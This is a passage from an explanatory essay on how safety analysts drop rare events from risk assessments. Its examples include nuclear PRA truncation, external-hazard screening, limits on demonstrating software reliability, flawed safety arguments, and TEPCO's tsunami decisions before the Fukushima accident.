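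Shared causes are a bigger problem because lowering the cutoff can't reveal a failure that is missing from the model. Suppose an accident requires an initiating event with a frequency of one in 100 per year and the failure of three valves, each of which fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the accident frequency is one in 100 billion per year, and dropping this cut set hardly matters. But if a maintenance mistake disables all three valves one time in 100,000, the frequency is one in 10 million per year, 10,000 times higher. If the analyst has left this mistake out of the model, the total will be stable however low the cutoff is set. The NRC expects a PRA to include common-cause failures, but analysts can include only the ones they have thought of.

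*The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events* (Grabaskas, Chen and Denning, 2022) explains that as an earthquake or other natural hazard becomes more severe, the probability that a plant's systems fail approaches 100%. A sequence of several failures can then be almost as frequent as the hazard.

A limit that suits one result may also be too high for another. In the invented table, a limit of one in 100 billion drops cut sets that contribute about 3 in 100 million per year to the core damage frequency. If large releases of radioactive material have a frequency of 5 in 100 million per year, the dropped cut sets could account for more than half of that frequency. Bérenguer, Dieulle and Vasseur note that several truncation methods were designed to give the probability of core damage to a fixed accuracy, and they treat newer measures of risk as a separate problem. Čepin's *Analysis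 of truncation limit in probabilistic safety assessment* (2005) proposed a method that sets stricter limits than the guidance of the time.

Sequences that include successes, such as "the first backup fails but the second works", are also a problem. The slide presentation *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* shows that truncating some of the alternatives used in place of minimal cut sets can both remove valid combinations and add invalid ones. The analyst then can't tell whether the answer is too high or too low.

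### When rare events do much of the harm

In all of these examples, the dropped events matter because there are many of them, but a few rare events can matter just as much if they are severe enough.

Suppose a type of disaster happens once in 100 years on average and kills between one person and 10 million. An analyst leaves out every disaster so large that a larger one happens less than once in a million years on average. How much of the risk this omits depends on how quickly frequency falls with size.

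In the first case, the frequency of more than N deaths falls as 1/N, so a disaster ten times as deadly is a tenth as frequent:

frequency of more than N deaths = 0.01 / N per year

The frequency falls to one in a million per year at 10,000 deaths, so the analyst drops all larger events. Because the fall in frequency exactly offsets the rise in deaths, each tenfold range of sizes (1 to 10 deaths, 10 to 100, and so on) contributes the same number of expected deaths, about 0.023 per year. The cutoff removes the top three of the seven ranges between one and 10 million deaths, and with them about 43% of the expected deaths.

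In the second case, the frequency falls as 1/N², so a disaster ten times as deadly is a hundredth as frequent. The frequency reaches one in a million at only 100 deaths. The analyst drops all larger disasters, but they account for just 1% of the expected deaths.

| | Falls as 1/N | Falls as 1/N² |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Disasters dropped | Above 10,000 deaths | Above 100 deaths |
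| Expected deaths dropped per year | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
| Share dropped | 43% | 1% |

In both cases the analyst drops one disaster in 10,000, so the analyst can't tell from that frequency whether the loss is trivial or close to half of the total.

The share in the first case also depends on the largest disaster considered possible and on how the analyst divides the disasters. If the maximum were a billion deaths instead of 10 million, there would be nine tenfold ranges, and the cutoff would remove five of them, or 56%. If the maximum stayed at 10 million but the analyst split each tenfold range into ten narrower bands and screened each band separately, the cutoff would remove everything above about 2,500 deaths, or 51%.

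*Screening of Other External Hazards* (2026), by Fiely, Gaussa and other engineers at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, estimates that meteorites more than 1.5 kilometres across hit the Earth with a frequency of about 7 in 10 million per year. A cutoff of one in a million per year would drop them, even though the paper notes that such an impact could affect the whole planet. If each impact is counted as devastating the Earth's entire surface, these meteorites account for about 92% of the area that meteorites of all sizes would be expected to devastate, based on the paper's figures for the smaller ones.

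### How current standards screen external hazards

NRC's 2020 guide gives three ways to screen an external hazard, such as a flood or a meteorite, out of a reactor PRA:

- The hazard meets the criteria in the NRC's Standard Review Plan.
- The version of the hazard that the plant was designed to withstand has a frequency below one in 100,000 per year, and would damage the core less than one time in ten.
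- The hazard would cause core damage less than once in a million years.

The second and third require a "demonstrably conservative" analysis. They are better than a cutoff on the hazard's frequency alone because the analyst has to consider how the plant would respond, but they still apply to one hazard at a time.

The guide endorses the 2009 edition of the industry's PRA standard (Federal Register, 2020). ANS published a newer edition, *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, in 2022, but Fiely and colleagues were still using the 2009 criteria in July 2026.

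Other countries and organisations use very different cutoffs. The table draws on the Nuclear Energy Agency's survey, *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

| Source | An external hazard can be dropped below |
|---|---|
| US industry standard | Core damage at 1 in a million per year |
| Canadian standard, existing reactors | Large release at 1 in 10 million per year |
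| ASAMPSA_E, a European research project | Fuel damage at 1 in 10 million per year, or 1% of the plant's total if that is lower |
| Swiss regulator | Core or fuel damage at 1 in a billion per year |

The American cutoff for core damage is 1,000 times higher than the Swiss one. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that many of the documents it reviewed gave no reason for their numbers.

One American list that the agency describes has 68 external hazards. If each contributed just under one in a million per year, an analyst could drop them all and leave out a total of nearly 7 in 100,000 per year. The real loss would be much smaller, because many hazards contribute nothing at a given site (a tsunami can't reach a plant far inland). But a cutoff that suits an old reactor may not suit a new one. Westinghouse's AP1000 has an estimated core damage frequency of 4 in 10 million per year from failures inside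 the plant, so a single hazard contributing just under one in a million could more than double its risk.

Under the NRC guide, analysts should therefore lower the cutoff for reactors with very low risk. Fiely and colleagues use one in 100 million per year and find that this makes it much harder to screen events out. They divide meteorites into 17 size classes and estimate how often each would devastate a particular site. Sixteen of the classes are each below the new cutoff, but together they add up to about 3.5 in 100 million per year. The total for all 17, which Fiely and colleagues correctly compare with the cutoff, is about 6 in 100 million per year, so meteorites cannot be screened out.

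One fair objection is that more analysis of hazards such as meteorite impacts would not make the plant safer. The meteorite total is about 3% of the AP1000's estimated core damage frequency from all hazards, and no reasonable design could survive a direct hit. One proposal is to screen out impacts so large that a reactor accident would add little to the destruction. This is sensible for a reactor designer because the designer can do nothing useful about such an impact, not because the impact is rare. A government deciding whether to search for asteroids could not use the same argument.

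The Nuclear Energy Agency mentions a weaker argument, that including an event with a frequency of one in 100 million per year could bias the results of a reactor PRA, because PRAs already leave out pandemics and wars, which are far more likely. The risks from a war and a reactor accident add together, so leaving out the war does not make the accident any less harmful.

### Ways to limit the loss

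The simplest remedy is to add up the frequencies of similar events before comparing them with a cutoff. Analysts still have good reasons to divide a hazard into classes, since a 30-metre meteorite and a one-kilometre one do different damage, but they can estimate the consequences for each class separately and screen the total, as Fiely and colleagues did. The guideline NEI 18-04 similarly groups event sequences into families.

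Analysts still have to decide which events to group together. If a group is too broad, they must either assume the worst consequence for every event in it, which exaggerates the risk, or use an average, which hides the worst event. Hazards that occur together, such as high winds and flooding in the same storm, are especially difficult. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency lets analysts drop such a combination if it adds less than 10% to the frequency of large early releases from failures inside the plant. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that the guidance gives no technical basis for the 10%.

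A second remedy is to limit the total risk that analysts may drop. If the limit were one in a million per year, an analyst with 1,000 events at one in 10 million each could drop only ten of them. Aviation regulators applied a similar idea when they divided an overall limit among an assumed 100 failure conditions.

The NRC's guidance on fires inside a plant lets an analyst stop studying an area in detail if a rough calculation shows that it contributes little risk, but the analyst must add the rough figure to the plant's total. This saves work without treating the risk as zero. Rough figures are usually pessimistic, so adding many of them can overstate the total risk. The total also leaves out areas that the analyst ruled out by judgement, which have no figure to add, and accidents that nobody has listed.

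Analysts can also screen on frequency and consequences together. Under guidelines from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages large dams, the case for further work weakens when a dam's yearly chance of failure is below one in 10,000 and its expected deaths are below 0.001 per year. If a failure would kill ten people, a yearly chance below one in 10,000 meets both limits. If it would kill 1,000 people, the chance must be below one in a million to meet the second limit, and for 10,000 people, below one in 10 million. The Bureau describes the limits as broad advice, not strict criteria.

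For the first invented disaster, where frequency falls as 1/N, the Bureau's lines would keep nearly every size. For the second, where it falls as 1/N², they would drop sizes above ten deaths, which account for 10% of the expected deaths. The lines would drop more of the expected deaths than the simple cutoff does in the second case, but far less in the first, where large disasters matter most.

An analyst using a rule like this has to estimate an event's consequences before dropping it, which is the work a frequency cutoff was meant to avoid. A rough estimate is often enough, because the analyst only needs to tell a failure that would kill 10 people from one that would kill 10,000.

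## Why very small frequencies are hard to establish

Every rule for dropping rare events depends on an estimate of how rare they are. A few decades of records are enough to check an estimate of one in ten per year, but no plant has run for the millions of years it would take to check one in a million. Analysts reach estimates that low by combining data on more common events in a model, so the estimates can't be more reliable than the model.

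### What a clean record can show

If a machine fails at random with a constant frequency f, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−f × T). This chance is 5% when f × T is about 3, and it is lower for any higher frequency. Engineers therefore use 3/T as the 95% upper bound on the frequency when a machine has run for T hours without failing.

To show a frequency of one in a billion per hour this way, an engineer needs 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of running one machine. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough to make the test practical.

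| Frequency to be shown | Failure-free experience needed | Time needed with a large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years | 75 years with 400 reactors |
| 1 in a million per reactor-year | 3 million reactor-years | 7,500 years with 400 reactors |
| 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours | 1,000 years with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |

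A single failure along the way raises the bound to about 4.7/T.

The bound is a limit on what can be established from the record, and the true frequency may be far lower. A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failing might fail only once every billion hours on average. But a machine that fails once every 1,000 hours on average would also have a 37% chance of running that long without failing.

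Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises an initial degree of belief as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for T hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another T hours without failing. The observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more. An observer who already has strong grounds for trusting the system can be more confident, but very little of that confidence comes from the test.

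### Software

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because valves wear out and thousands of them are in use. Software fails, rather than from wear, when an unusual input reaches a mistake that has been in the program from the start, so engineers have no table of component failure rates for it.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined whether testing could establish very small failure probabilities. They considered a requirement that a flight-control program have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. To see one failure, testers would typically need to run a single copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

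Developers usually fix each fault as they find it and can fit a curve to the improvement to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs per second the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault.

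Littlewood and Strigini explain that finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to rule that out is another long period of testing.

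Other kinds of evidence provide limited help. If a company has built ten programs by the same method and all ten met their targets, an observer with no prior opinion should still estimate a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will fall short. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may leave out something about the real world.

There are exceptions, because the failure rate that can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per input to test could in theory be tested to the same standard in about 16 months. An emergency shutdown system is closer to this case than a flight-control system is. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers let engineers simulate far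 more operation than in 1990, but point out that the result then depends on whether the simulator is faithful and testers can recognise a wrong output. They also reject a common reading of their earlier work, that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

Aviation regulators do not ask for a failure probability for software, because no available method could support one. Their guidance sets out development and checking practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the software still had to have a very low failure probability, and that good practice does not demonstrate it. They preferred designs that do not need such reliable software. Draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 took this approach by ruling out the assumption that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which forces designers to add other protection.

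The safety record of airliners suggests that their software is very reliable, but that evidence built up in service, after regulators had approved the aircraft.

### Savannah River's 65 years without a crash

The 3/T bound can also test a claim that a record with no events justifies a lower estimate. DOE's Savannah River Site in South Carolina covers about 310 square miles. For small private aircraft there, DOE's standard on aircraft crashes gives a rate of 2.0 crashes per 10,000 square miles per year. In 2015, analysts at the site cut this rate to 0.5, arguing that the standard's rate implied three or four crashes on the site in 65 years and there had been none.

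The site's record amounts to 310 × 65, or about 20,000 square-mile-years.

| Assumed rate, per 10,000 square miles per year | Crashes expected in 65 years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (DOE's standard) | 4.0 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 0.5 (the site's figure) | 1.0 | 37% |

The analysts had reason to doubt the standard's rate, because a clean record would be surprising if that rate were right. But the record only supports an upper bound of about 1.5 crashes per square mile in 10,000 years, three times the rate they chose for the site. Their rate of 0.5 is a reasonable estimate, but DOE's one-in-a-million cutoff calls for a more cautious one. For a building with a target area of 0.01 square miles, the standard's rate gives 2 crashes in a million years and the upper bound gives 1.5, so the crash stays in the analysis either way. The site's rate gives 0.5,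 which is below the cutoff, so the crash is left out.

The lower rate removed aircraft crashes from the analysis of every defence nuclear facility at Savannah River. DNFSB staff called the reasoning flawed because it used the site's past to predict its future. That objection would also rule out DOE's own rates, which come from past crashes. A better objection is that one site's record is too short to support a fourfold cut in the rate, and that flying in the area may change. The staff also found that the analysts had left out Forest Service and Army training flights because the site had procedures to control them. DOE's methods do not allow analysts to exclude flights for that reason at this stage.

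### Estimates built from tested parts

The usual answer to the statistical limit is to estimate an accident's frequency from the failure rates of the separate barriers against it. If an accident requires three barriers to fail, and each fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, engineers can support each figure with about 3,000 failure-free tests. Multiplying the three figures gives one in a billion after 9,000 tests, instead of the 3 billion needed to test for the whole accident directly.

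This is how a PRA works, and Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, defend it as the right basis for decisions about complex, dangerous systems. It lets engineers rank the contributors to risk and decide what to fix. But Youngblood and Dezfuli warn against relying only on a comparison of the final number with a threshold. Failure rates are not "constants of nature", and a low rate measured on one set of pumps applies to another only if the second set is built and maintained equally well.

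The multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider this reasonable for separate pieces of hardware with their own power supplies, but not for software. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, the computer takes a majority vote, and each version fails once in a million runs. With one run per second, wrong answers would win the vote about once in 100 million hours if the versions failed independently, but could win as often as once in 100 hours if the versions tended to fail together.

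Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

Testers can't easily check whether software versions fail independently when joint failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but actually do so once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent.

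A model also leaves out failures that nobody has thought of. On 18 December 1995, a reactor at the South Texas Project shut down automatically, and three of its 57 control rods stopped slightly short of the bottom of the core. All the rods had passed a drop test after the last refuelling. Investigators found that fuel assemblies of a new design became prone to buckling after long exposure to radiation, a problem nobody had expected in reactors of that type. The designers had included a safety margin, so the rods still went in far enough to shut down the reactor.

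Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, use this case to argue that risk models always underestimate the risk, because nobody can give a probability to an undiscovered failure. Models can also overestimate it when pessimistic inputs outweigh the missing failures, as the radar data from Oak Ridge suggest for some aircraft crashes. For new technology, though, undiscovered failures often account for most of the risk. Youngblood and Dezfuli note that a new type of rocket has a very real chance of failing at least once in its first several flights, usually from causes its designers missed or underrated.

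### When the argument itself may be wrong

The chance that an analysis contains a serious mistake can be much larger than the probability it produces. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability:

P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. A reader who finds the argument solid might still give it a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and put the probability of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

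| Calculated probability | Chance of a flaw | Probability if flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

Possible flaws hardly affect the first row, but they account for nearly all of the total in the others, so reducing the calculated figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion makes almost no difference to the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 when discussing the risk that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. The chance of an error in the physics mattered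 more than that number, whatever the real risk was.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds: a wrong background theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a sound theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Boeing's assumption that overheating in a 787 battery would stay within one cell was also a modelling error.

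To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start from a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This is a loose guide to engineering safety analyses, which differ in subject and review. It may also understate the chance of a flaw, because many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

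One safety argument about particle colliders did turn out to be flawed. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists worried that it might create "strange matter" that could convert the whole planet into the same substance. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance that it was unsound. The collider had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it had seemed. They put the corrected risk below one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion still held, so a flaw in a safety argument does not by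 itself show that the machine is dangerous.

When the calculated figure is one in a billion, doubt about the argument could raise the estimate much more than lower it, because the figure is already so close to zero. Some small probabilities can still be known reliably. Lottery operators, for example, know the odds of a jackpot very well because they designed the draw and can inspect it.

A second, independent argument helps more than a lower probability estimate from the first. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists used three arguments to conclude that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they would be dangerous only if they could also shed their electric charge, which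 current physics makes unlikely. If both arguments failed, the long survival of certain dense stars under constant cosmic-ray bombardment would still show that such black holes could not consume the Earth quickly.

### The flawed branch is itself a guess

The formula's obvious weakness is its term for the probability of the event if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to have much idea of this value for the collider, so anyone can choose a high value to make the total frightening or a low one to make it reassuring.

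One response is to calculate how low the guessed chance of disaster would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must then stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. A reader can then check whether anyone has given a reason to believe it is that low.

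Conservative Bayesian methods replace the guess with a worst case. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, ask an assessor for the safety claim, a confidence that it is true, and the highest failure probability that could apply if it is false. Suppose the claimed failure probability is one in a billion per use, the confidence is 99%, and the worst case is one in 1,000. The probability of failure on the next use is then at most about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. A stricter claim held with the same confidence would barely lower that limit.

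The bound falls as a system is used without accidents, because a very dangerous system would soon have one. Bishop and colleagues give an example that starts with 80% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 missions, and no limit on its failure rate if that claim is wrong. After 1,000 missions without an accident, the bound falls to about one in 10,000. The worst remaining possibility is then a system that fails about once in 1,000 missions, which is often enough to matter but still leaves a fair chance of completing 1,000 missions without an accident.

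Evidence for a weaker backup claim can lower the estimated risk from the start of operation. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight, while the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. A passenger on a new type would face a risk of up to about one in 1,000 per flight. If separate evidence showed that even the worse types had a probability of at most one in 10,000, that upper limit would fall to about one in 100,000. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, conclude that evidence for even a modest level of safety is valuable in early operation, although it would be redundant if the main claim were certain.

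In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby uses this approach to explain why aircraft certification works better than the test-time arithmetic suggests. A new type enters service with only a few aircraft, so regulators first need confidence in perhaps six months of limited flying, which flight tests can provide. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. If something goes wrong, regulators can ground the aircraft, as they did with the 787.

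These methods still depend on somebody's judgement of how confident to be, but they make that judgement explicit, and regulators could compare it with how often past safety claims have failed. They also require a system that is used many times in a short period. An aircraft type can make thousands of flights in its first months, but it may take centuries for a wave large enough to test a sea wall to occur.

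### Learning from near misses

Analysts can learn more from a short record by studying precursors, the smaller events that would have led to an accident if one more thing had gone wrong. Suppose 100 chemical plants have each run for 20 years, a total of 2,000 plant-years, without an explosion. That record alone gives an upper bound of 1.5 explosions per 1,000 plant-years. Suppose the plants also recorded 200 gas leaks, the automatic valve failed to stop ten of them, and data from elsewhere suggest that one in 50 unstopped leaks explodes. The estimate is 0.1 leaks per plant-year × 0.05 × 0.02, or one explosion per 10,000 plant-years.

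In *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, Pasman and Rogers describe a more careful version, hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The analyst pools precursor records from a whole industry, allows for differences between plants, and then adjusts the result to fit one plant's history.

The estimate covers only accidents that give warning, and depends on someone taking the warning seriously. Youngblood and Dezfuli point out that the problems that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia had appeared on earlier flights, but NASA's procedures had not revealed their significance. They want engineers to define normal behaviour in advance and investigate every departure from it, even those that don't look like near misses.

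### Known events judged negligible

Some disasters come from scenarios that analysts had considered but did not expect to happen, because they judged the probability negligible. The risk researcher Terje Aven counts these as one of three types of "black swan", an extreme event that surprises people. The other two types are events unknown to everyone and events known to other people but not to the analysts.

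A frequency cutoff can leave analysts surprised by an event they had already listed, because it removes events they estimate to be rare enough. More brainstorming would not prevent this, because the mistake is in the estimate or in how much the analysts trusted it. The tsunami at Fukushima is the best-known example.

Pasman and Rogers write that a considerable number of major accidents followed scenarios that someone had excluded as improbable. They give no count, and the pattern partly reflects hindsight, because nobody investigates the many excluded scenarios that never happen. Their explanation, which is still worth taking seriously, is that the cost of protective measures usually drives the decision to exclude a scenario, and that the wide uncertainty in its probability makes this possible. They also quote a warning from Aven and Enrico Zio that the "disguised subjectivity" of risk assessments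 is open to abuse.

According to Pasman and Rogers, independent analysts can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude, especially when they leave out the uncertainties. One team could then keep a scenario that another team, using the same cutoff, would drop.

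## Fukushima, and protection that does not depend on the estimate

In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Its accepted estimate was 5.7 metres. TEPCO doubted the assumptions behind the higher figure and built nothing to keep out such a wave. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site to a height of 14 to 15 metres, and three reactor cores melted. People at the company and its regulator had judged the wave, or what it could do, too unlikely to act on, although no numerical cutoff had removed it from the plant's safety analysis.

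### The design tsunami

The land at the site originally rose 30 to 35 metres above the sea. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a study by the International Atomic Energy Agency, TEPCO dug it down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6, mainly to save on pumping cooling water uphill. The seawater pumps, which carried heat from the reactors to the ocean, stood at 4 metres.

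TEPCO first designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached at a port 50 kilometres to the south. The records of damaging earthquakes near the site went back only about 400 years. Engineers in other countries allowed for short records by taking the largest known earthquake in the region, increasing its magnitude, and assuming it would strike as close to the plant as possible. This method requires no estimate of frequency, and the IAEA concludes that it would have given a wave close to the 2008 figure.

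In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a standard method for calculating tsunami heights. TEPCO used it to run 145 simulations, and the highest wave was 5.7 metres. But the method took its earthquakes from a fixed list based on past events, and the list had none in the deep ocean trench directly off Fukushima, so more simulations could not have corrected the omission.

### The calculations that TEPCO set aside

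In a 2006 trial of a probabilistic method still under development, TEPCO estimated the frequency of a tsunami higher than 10 metres at between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. TEPCO presented the work at a conference but did not treat the estimate as the real frequency. The abstract, *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, acknowledges that a tsunami could exceed any height the designers chose.

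The 2008 calculation followed a warning from the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. The warning did not include a model of the wave, so TEPCO used one from an 1896 earthquake farther north. A separate trial calculation used an earthquake in 869, known partly from the sand its tsunami left inland.

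| Year | Basis | Height at Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 m | Used it as the design height |
| 2002 | JSCE method | 5.7 m | Raised the seawater pumps' motors |
| 2008 | Earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | 9.3 m at the pumps for Units 1 to 4, up to 15.7 m on the site | Asked for more study |
| 2008–09 | Earthquake of 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m | Asked for more study |
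| 2009 | JSCE method, newer data | 6.1 m | Raised pumps again |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m before landfall, 14 to 15 m on the site | |

TEPCO had some reasons for doubt. There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, and a government disaster council had declined to assume one. Japanese seismologists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake in the trench credible. TEPCO drilled five boreholes to look for traces of the 869 tsunami and found traces in only two. A spokesman quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* said the company had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models".

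These were good reasons to keep studying the wave, but they did not justify leaving the plant unprotected in the meantime. In 2009 the utilities asked JSCE to review its list of earthquakes, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami measures. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) reports that TEPCO told the regulator about the 2008 result on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The following year TEPCO gave another reason for the delay, admitting that it had played down the danger because it feared the financial and regulatory costs (*Japan's TEPCO admits downplaying tsunami risk*, 2012).

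Another company facing similar uncertainty did act. At Tokai Daini, farther down the coast, the JSCE method estimated a wave height of 4.9 metres. The local government then published a scenario that gave 5.7 metres, and the operator decided on a 7-metre wall around its emergency seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there, higher than the JSCE estimate but lower than the wall.

### A small step in height, a large jump in harm

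The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. and cut all the plant's outside power lines. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started to power the cooling systems. The highest waves came about 50 minutes later. Marks on the walls, recorded in TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, show that the water stood 4 to 5 metres deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings.

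The flood wrecked the seawater pumps and the switchgear that distributed electricity. Of the 12 diesel generators in service, only an air-cooled one at Unit 6 kept working. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, so the operators could not read their instruments. Fuel damage at Unit 1 began three or four hours after the earthquake. The batteries at Unit 3 lasted about 30 hours, nearly four times their design life, and its fuel began to fail about half a day later. Unit 2's cooling stopped after about 70 hours.

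Fukushima Daini, a sister plant 12 kilometres to the south, stands on ground 12 metres high. The tsunami there was about 9 metres high, and the operators shut down all four reactors safely. The outcomes at the two plants differed far more than the wave heights did, which is a cliff-edge effect. At Daiichi, water a little below the 10-metre ground level would have destroyed pumps on the shore, while water above that level could reach the generators, batteries and switchgear together.

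The flood may not explain all the damage. The independent commission set up by Japan's parliament (NAIIC) thought the earthquake might have caused a small coolant leak at Unit 1 before the water arrived. TEPCO denied that the earthquake had damaged any essential safety equipment.

### What low probabilities explain, and what delay explains

In 2006, TEPCO estimated the frequency of a wave higher than 10 metres at no more than one in 100,000 per year. If TEPCO had believed that estimate, a frequency cutoff could have justified leaving the plant as it was. Britain's design basis for natural hazards, for example, excludes events less frequent than one in 10,000 per year. British operators would still have had to study such a wave as a possible severe accident.

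The estimate was probably much too low. In *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017) calculated how often a wave as high as the one in 2011 should occur at a point off the Fukushima coast, as if they were working the day before the disaster. The frequency was less than one in a million per year with older models, which limited earthquakes to the largest size on record, and about one in 1,000 per year with models that allowed larger ones.

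| Assumed frequency | Chance of such a wave in 40 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million per year | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 4% |

Unit 1 had been running for almost exactly 40 years when the tsunami came. Sugino and colleagues built the new model using lessons from 2011, so its result was not available at the time. But Acton and Hibbs cite sediment studies from the decade before the accident that found huge tsunamis had struck the region about once every thousand years. A cutoff of one in a million per year, applied to the older models, would have excluded a wave that may have been a thousand times more frequent than the estimate.

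In a 2006 guideline, Japan's regulators asked that plants withstand a tsunami that might come "very scarcely" during their working lives, but they gave no numerical frequency. NAIIC found that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had let operators leave station blackouts out of their planning. A station blackout is the loss of all alternating current, from both the grid and the emergency generators. NISA's grounds were that a blackout was improbable and that the plants had other safeguards. It then had the operators draft the justification themselves.

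Of the decisions made at Fukushima, that one came closest to screening out a rare event, and it may have done more harm than the error in the estimated wave height. Preparations for a blackout could have helped whether a flood, a fire or an earthquake had cut the power.

Delay and weak regulation also contributed to the Fukushima accident. NAIIC found that since 2006 both NISA and TEPCO had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA never formally reviewed TEPCO's tsunami calculations, and the tsunami part of a safety check that began in 2006 was not due until 2016. NISA also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NAIIC called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

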